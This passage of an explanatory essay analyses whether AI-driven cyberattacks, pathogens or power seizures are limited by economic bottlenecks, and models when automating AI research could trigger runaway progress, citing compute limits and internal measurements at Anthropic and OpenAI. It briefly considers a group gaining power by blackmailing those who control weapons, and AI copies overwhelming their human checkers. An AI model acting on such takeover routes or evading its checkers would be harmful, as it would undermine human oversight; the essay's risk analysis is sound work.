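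No economic statistic could have shown this in advance, because nobody was buying the work of unreleased models and the companies had kept the results secret. Financial markets reacted only once the news was leaking out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled the markets. The flaws would have shown up in GDP only if somebody had exploited them, and then as a loss.

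The episode is stronger evidence of capability than of danger. A mathematical weakness is not yet a working attack, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. As far as anyone has said, defenders also found the weakness before attackers did. The companies argue that such tests are meant to find weaknesses early, so that people have time to replace what is broken.

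But moving to the new standards is slower than the discovery was. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have better AI than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Banks, hospitals, government offices and everyone else have to do the same. This kind of defence resembles production because it requires many people to complete many different tasks, and each system left on the old standard gives attackers a way in. An AI that is superhuman only at mathematics speeds up the discovery but does little for the migration, so weak links can slow protection as well as growth.

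Harm from AI might itself slow growth. Moll and Imas think several things could keep growth below 10%, including AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value. If such incidents became common, the world would be more dangerous and double-digit growth less likely.

### The attacker has weak links too

Attacking is harder than the argument so far suggests. An attack is also a kind of production, and it can stall if a single ingredient is missing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard model in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. A superhuman capability adds to the threat, but somebody must also want to use it, the target must be exposed, and the damage must be hard to contain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats catastrophes as pathways that can be stopped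 at more than one point.

Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A capable group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first nine but only a 1% chance of completing the tenth, so the whole plan works about 0.4% of the time. If AI perfects one of the nine easier steps, that chance barely changes, but if it perfects the tenth, the chance rises to 39%. The weak-link argument therefore applies to attackers too, and a superhuman skill is most dangerous when it supplies an ability they lack.

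The number of attempts matters as well. A 0.4% chance, tried 100 times independently, gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) makes this point about nuclear weapons, which were just about manageable because only a few groups had them and others could monitor those groups. He asks what would happen if 8 billion people each had a red button. An AI system that anyone can rent is closer to that situation than a missile is, although companies can refuse requests and close accounts.

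The asymmetry applies best to cyberattacks. Their steps are mostly digital, attackers lose little when an attempt fails, and one flaw in a widely used component exposes everyone who relies on it. Slow GDP growth is therefore very little reassurance that AI won't make cyberattacks more dangerous. Weak links still limit the damage, because an attacker must defeat backups and repair engineers to do lasting harm to a power grid or a bank.

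Engineered pathogens are a mixed case. Jones imagines somebody asking an AI for a virus far deadlier than smallpox that shows no symptoms for three weeks. Designing it is cognitive work, but making it takes equipment, materials, skilled people and probably repeated experiments. Jones lists real-world experiments among the bottlenecks on AI's benefits, and they would slow this harm too. AI removes the main obstacle if people have lacked knowledge, but its advice helps less if they have lacked laboratory skill. Once somebody releases the virus, it copies itself without a factory. The protection therefore comes from the few steps before release, which depend very little on how fast the economy is growing.

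The reply is strongest for harms that need large-scale physical production, such as a war fought with millions of autonomous weapons or a seizure of power by a group whose machines no longer depend on human workers. Such a group would need mines, power stations, chip factories and people or robots to run them. AI able to supply all that would be broadly capable, and its effects on the economy would be hard to miss. However, the group could avoid building its own capacity by persuading, paying or blackmailing people who already control weapons and power stations.

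How much slow growth should reassure us therefore depends on how unlikely it would be if AI were already dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can do grave damage through cyberattacks, and that slow growth is 90% likely if it can and 95% likely if it can't. Seeing slow growth should lower their estimate only to 19%. Now suppose the 20% is the chance that AI is already running a fast-growing industrial base without people, and that slow growth is only 10% likely if it is and still 95% likely if it isn't. Their estimate should then fall to about 3%. These probabilities are invented, and the 10% may be too low, since Binder's calculation allows physical production to soar while falling prices hold GDP growth down. Electricity generation and the number of working robots would be better indicators of such an industrial base than GDP.

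## When does automating AI research make AI progress accelerate?

The dangers of narrow capability would arrive sooner if AI sped up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this speedup that applies to any relationship between algorithms and research. Most forecasters use a more specific equation from Charles Jones's original 1995 semi-endogenous growth model.

### Jones's equation

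dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In forecasts of AI progress, A usually stands for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, an AI system of a given ability needs half as much computing power to run. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each one is.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

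The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes easy gains that AI researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

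With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. To keep the growth rate constant, L has to grow just fast enough to offset the harder ideas:

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

Efficiency therefore doubles λ/β times each time cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to software research. A year of work by 200 people counts as twice as much effort as a year of work by 100.

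### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. The number of AI researchers depends on C, the computing power available to run them, and on how efficiently they run, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). A rise in efficiency now has two effects. It adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ, and it uses up ideas, which lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on β. If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives the same answer, since the effect of past progress is 1 − β, the effect of the research loop is λ, and their sum is above 1 only if λ is above β.

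Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the condition without algebra. Once cumulative research effort has doubled, adding another 1% to it takes twice as much work. If efficiency has more than doubled in the meantime, there are more than twice as many AI researchers to do that work, so adding 1% takes less time than it did before the doubling.

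Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the human population as a historical example. Starting from 200 million, its successive doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people to think of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect any acceleration in AI to end too, as software approaches its physical limits and r falls below 1. Jones's equation keeps r constant, so it will eventually predict too much growth.

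Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### How long a thousandfold gain takes

Suppose computing power is fixed, λ is 1 and efficiency at first triples every year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use about this rate for recent language models, although their figure is for the efficiency of training a model and the equation needs the efficiency of running one. If A starts at 1, the solution after t years is

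A = [1 − (1 − β) × ln 3 × t]^(−1/(1−β))

or simply 3^t when β is 1.

| β | r | Time to a 10-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a 1,000,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 2.7 years | 13.6 years | 68 years |

Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is tripling every three months if β is 0.8 but every four years if β is 1.2. With β at 0.8, the equation has efficiency reaching infinity at about 4.6 years, less than four months after the millionfold gain. Yet the first tenfold gain takes between 1.7 and 2.7 years in all three cases, so it would be hard to tell from early progress which case applied.

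Acceleration can also be fairly gradual. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), λ exceeds β by 0.39, so efficiency has to grow roughly 370-fold (about 8.5 doublings) before its growth rate rises tenfold. With a smaller gap, such as when λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the same rise takes a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

The table assumes that AI researchers start at today's pace. If they did ten times as much research as the people they replaced, progress would start ten times as fast and every duration in the table would be a tenth as long. Even with β at 1.2, a thousandfold gain would then take about 16 months. Whether r is above 1 is therefore the wrong test of whether automated research is safe. Ord similarly observes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year without any acceleration.

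### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, consider any value of r from 0.5 to 2 reasonable today, after allowing for scarce research compute. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain takes 1.8 years if r is 2 and about 900 years if r is 0.5. This range is too wide to support a forecast, but it makes an acceleration hard to dismiss.

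Much of the evidence comes from fields where researchers have tracked software efficiency for years. The research group Epoch AI estimated an r of about 1.4 for training image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources) and 3.5 for problem solvers. Only the ImageNet estimate is about the kind of AI that might do research.

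Efficiency data also omit improvements that let AI do something new. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill convert these improvements into equivalent efficiency gains. If an improvement helps AI research as much as halving the cost of running the system would, they count it as one doubling of software. They say this raises the estimate significantly, and they cite Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), which includes both this adjustment and a reduction for scarce compute. The conversion is reasonable in principle, but someone has to judge how much a new ability helps research.

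Ho and Whitfill estimated r directly for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. All three central estimates were above 1, with very wide uncertainty. Counting a field's papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For instance, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research.

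Their second method uses data on OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency tripled each year over the same period, which implies an r of about 0.96.

This estimate is probably too low in one respect, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where inputs have likely grown more slowly. Including academics would mean fewer doublings of input for the same improvement in software, and so a higher r. Ho and Whitfill also have to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up that growth. And their calculation includes growth in research compute, whereas an acceleration driven by software alone would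 have to happen with the compute developers already had.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give a roughly 50% chance that software research alone would sustain acceleration, provided that people don't deliberately slow it down. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, so a probability far from 50% is hard to justify.

### Chips and money

Holding computing power fixed isolates the effect of software but omits the ways better AI could increase computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects by modelling a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive.

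This network has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. For example, better AI software helps design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas, growth is explosive, meaning it accelerates beyond any constant rate.

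In a simple version of the technological loop, the modeller can add up the sectors' r values. Suppose software has an r of 0.9, too low to accelerate alone. Suppose also that chip research has an r of 4, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think plausible, and that AI does 5% of it. If AI and human work combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, chip research contributes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though people still do 95% of the chip research. The sum assumes that better designs turn into working chips immediately.

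The economic loop can make as much difference. In the slowest case in the table, β is 1.2. If every 1% gain in efficiency brings in enough money to buy 0.25% more computing power, AI labour is proportional to A^1.25 instead of A. Progress then accelerates because 1.25 is larger than β, and the thousandfold gain takes 5.3 years instead of 13.6. Computing power grows less than sixfold over those 5.3 years, which would be slow by recent standards.

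This loop depends on funding for AI research, so weak links that hold down GDP could also weaken the loop. But AI developers can also raise money from investors who expect future profits, so the loop could start before AI has added much to GDP.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors produce a singularity, the point at which the equations reach infinity, within six years. The 5% figure is the most informative part of this result because it means that AI needs to help only a little outside software. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it doesn't predict when AI developers will achieve it. Any essential research tasks that people still had to do would be bottlenecks, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that the result still holds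 as long as automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate, in numbers they call very rough, that including AI-designed chips raises the chance of acceleration from about 50% to 75%, and that including robots that build chip factories raises it to 90%. These feedback loops are slower than the software loop, because somebody has to build a factory before its chips can run AI researchers. A forecast that leaves them out will underestimate the chance of acceleration, and one that includes them but ignores the delay will predict acceleration too early.

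### How long each round takes

A model that reaches infinity in 4.6 years is wrong by then, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual defence is that the equation may fit well for a long time before it fails, just as exponential growth describes a young animal population that will eventually run out of food. Ord accepts this defence but argues that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

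The growth rate of A can keep rising forever while A stays finite at every date, even in a smooth equation such as dA/dt = A × log A. Ord thinks an equation like this is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they can build on one another's findings. In Jones's equation, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, because the equation allows only powers of A.

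Ord's more important objection is that AI improves in rounds rather than smoothly. In each round, an AI system helps design its successor, and developers have to train and deploy the successor before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time. To reach infinity by some date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

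In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if every round takes at least a month, AI completes at most twelve rounds a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Even rounds that shrink towards zero may not shrink fast enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit.

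Leaving out the generation time makes the first thousandfold gain in efficiency arrive only slightly too early in a forecast, and nearly all of the error comes afterwards. In the earlier case with β at 0.8, suppose instead that AI improves in six-month rounds and that the efficiency at the start of each round sets the growth rate for that round. Efficiency then passes a thousandfold gain after 4 years instead of 3.4. At 4.6 years, when the smooth equation reaches infinity, efficiency in the version with rounds has risen about 44,000-fold.

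Ord expects the generation time to reach a floor. Some rounds take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, but those improvements probably run out quickly if the model doesn't change. A round that improves the main phase of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. If each round still improved AI by the same proportion once the floor was reached, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate than human researchers had sustained, and would level off later as AI approached other limits. Safety checks that lengthened each round would also slow this growth.

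Ho and Whitfill also point out that Jones's equation, written for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, does not limit how much research can happen at once. With enough AI researchers, it predicts nearly unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by Philip Trammell in which existing software and research effort complement each other (σ below 1), so a sudden increase in researchers cannot improve the software all at once. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

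Measuring the growth rate will not show whether AI is on course to reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues, it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, the time between rounds of the loop, which would show how much room remained for it to speed up. That seems more useful than another estimate of r, since developers could measure generation times quite accurately.

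### More AI researchers or more capable ones

In all these calculations, AI becomes cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. Ord points out that this is an efficiency or labour explosion, whereas people who worry about an intelligence explosion usually mean AI becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the difference with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Infinitely many copies of it would probably have little effect on the world.

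Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. This argument is convincing if AI can already do all the research, as the substitution L = C × A assumes. If AI lacks an essential skill, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, extra copies will lack it too, and the models will predict too much progress.

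Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether correcting the omission would raise or lower r. A somewhat more intelligent researcher might be worth many ordinary ones, which would raise r. But intelligence may have improved more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and finds that software progress explodes only if the return that governs long-run growth is above 1, so a high r for efficiency alone may not be enough.

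Even unlimited efficiency might leave AI weak at work that a computer can't check. Ord suspects that performance on such work could level off. He adds that METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, could become infinite if an AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, though it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

In Jones's equation, A could rise by the same amount whether developers ran a thousand times as many copies of a familiar system or built a more intelligent successor, but the two would create different problems for people trying to keep control. The copies could overwhelm the people who check their work, though developers would still know roughly what each copy could do. The successor might have abilities that nobody had tested.

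## Does scarce computing power stop the acceleration, and what do measurements show?

A thousand extra copies of an AI researcher can think of a thousand times as many improvements, but they have no extra chips for testing them. Researchers often can't tell whether a change to a training method works until they have trained a model with it, which takes research compute. If research needs experiments as well as thought, automating the thought might speed up progress for a while and then add very little.

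### The compute ceiling

The CES function from the example of writing and checking software also puts a number on this objection. Let E be the experiments that a company's research compute can run, L the cognitive labour of its people and AI systems, and R the research effort that results:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Set E and L to 1 today, which makes R equal to 1, and keep E there because compute is fixed. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Unlimited labour therefore removes the second term and leaves

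R = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

If σ is 0.5, scarce compute stops the acceleration almost immediately. If σ is 0.9, a hundredfold increase in labour has nearly as much effect as in the Cobb–Douglas case, and the ceiling is still far above the level reached.

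Equal weights are only a convention. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, the weight on compute is its share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. With that weight, the three ceilings fall to 1.5, 5 and 38.

When research effort reaches a limit, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for progress to accelerate when software improves but compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r must exceed 2 if labour and compute have equal weights, and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds. If σ is below 1, acceleration can last only if ideas get easier to find, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. In the earlier example with β at 0.8, a thousandfold gain in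 efficiency took 3.4 years. With compute fixed and equal weights, it takes 21 years when σ is 1 and 46 years when σ is 0.8.

### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the purchases of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that decade relative to researchers' pay. If computing power can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used regression to estimate σ from how strongly the companies responded, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

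Their baseline estimate is 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use six times as much of it per employee, and scarce compute would not stop an acceleration.

But the companies' largest models were growing at the same time, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. This estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes. If σ is zero, even unlimited AI labour would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

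The estimates differ because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became cheaper and took a growing share of research budgets, as expected if compute substitutes well for labor. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Its share of budgets also grew, as expected if labor can't easily replace experiments.

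Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for raw compute, but adding model size to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if the raw compute version were right.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the near-zero estimate reflects little more than how headcount moved with prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between this ratio of nine to one and the assumed ratio of one to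 three, but the two can hardly describe the same thing.

### Ways round the shortage

Sceptics often take their value of σ from studies of other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI used 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value limits software progress to between five and six times today's pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the range of economic estimates as roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He argues that σ is likely to be higher for AI research than for manufacturing.

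Some of Davidson's reasons concern how economists measure σ. They usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also count workers without allowing for how clever or quick those workers are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. Also, σ tends to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever has become plentiful. A washing-machine maker might need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks millions of fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

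He also estimates σ by working backwards from the ceiling on speed. With unlimited superintelligent labour, a company could stop unpromising experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of its software, so he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible. This puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He acknowledges that the argument rests on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, but it is circular because it uses an assumed maximum speed to estimate σ, which was supposed to predict that speed.

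His best argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, then E and L both double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better software does not allow more of them because companies will use the efficiency gains to train bigger models. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, making near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero but much weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because AI companies hired so many researchers over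 the same period that the extra labour could have offset the scarcity of experiments.

Forethought's note concludes that compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't matter much until late, after labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula gives less support for a fast acceleration, because a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if σ is 0.83. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

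### Algorithms that need scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if what works on a small model also works on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold.

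Forecasters usually measure software progress as whatever extra training compute does not explain, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what could go wrong with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further from 100 to a million adds nothing until somebody buys more chips. If reality is at all like this, some of the gains that go into estimates of r were really joint products of better algorithms and bigger computers, and a software-only acceleration would not get them.

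Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, so they had no reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would search for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academics with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Whether there are many or few, past rates of progress are a poor guide to progress with fixed compute.

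Bottlenecks can also occur within the software. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, since AI should be most useful where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making an existing model run faster, and less useful in designing a new type of model.

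### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable. The answer already includes the effect of any bottlenecks, so they don't need to choose a value for σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

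The loop sustains itself if

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

where efficiency is in natural logarithms. Research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Data from Epoch AI give 6.5 for the last term, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. To keep up that pace with no extra staff or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research effort by themselves. That requires about 15% per point.

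To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies failed to show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a later survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This makes the product of the three terms about 0.56, so improvements in AI supply a little over half of the extra effort needed for the next improvement.

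The 9% is the weakest number in the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" on the quantity it estimates. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rather than the one whose score they use. METR (2026), which ran its own survey of technical workers, warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like this accurately. A researcher who works four times as fast also does not produce four times as much research if experiments still take as long.

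Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, bases his estimate on the amount of code merged rather than on opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. An exact doubling over 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point.

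But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure has probably been rising.

The threshold itself depends on how fast software has been improving, and estimates vary widely. The table keeps the other inputs as they are.

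| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Basis | Gain in effort per ECI point that sustains the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | pretraining, the value in the calibration | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages, a 2026 estimate | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% is already enough. Under the lowest, which is perhaps most relevant if compute stopped growing, AI would need to be several times more useful than it has been.

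The growth of research effort is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs have been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of input has produced less progress than the calibration assumes, and the threshold is higher. The value of 6.5 is also suspect if algorithms depend on scale in the way Gundlach and colleagues found. The comparison between 9% and 15% shows what to measure but is not good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration is still some way off.

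### Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their first detailed estimate of how much a leading developer had sped up. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

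The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

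METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

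Even if training compute does not explain the acceleration, research compute, which is used to run experiments, might. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose researchers become twice as productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and if Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from its accounts, but the inference is plausible. It matters for whether scarce compute limits the acceleration, because any speed-up that depended on buying more research compute would not continue through a chip shortage.

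OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures individual tasks instead of overall progress. It estimates how often the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers finished their assignments without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

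Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but it doesn't necessarily double the speed of research. If a project needs both code that agents usually get right and code they usually get wrong, the second kind will determine when it finishes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks, and that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

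OpenAI's figures also begin to fill the gap that Cunningham and colleagues found in the data on how much companies spend running AI for research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million, so for these researchers AI is no longer a small expense compared with a salary.

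The compute objection would be weaker if AI could choose experiments well. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's published comparison of how well Claude and human researchers make AI research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

A win rate doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions would save. If AI chose experiments twice as efficiently as people do, a company with a fixed number of chips would in effect have twice the research compute. The ceiling would also double, from 2 to 4 at a σ of 0.5. Good judgement would then replace some compute, as Davidson expects, though perhaps less of it near the frontier, where each run uses so much compute that a company can do only a few.

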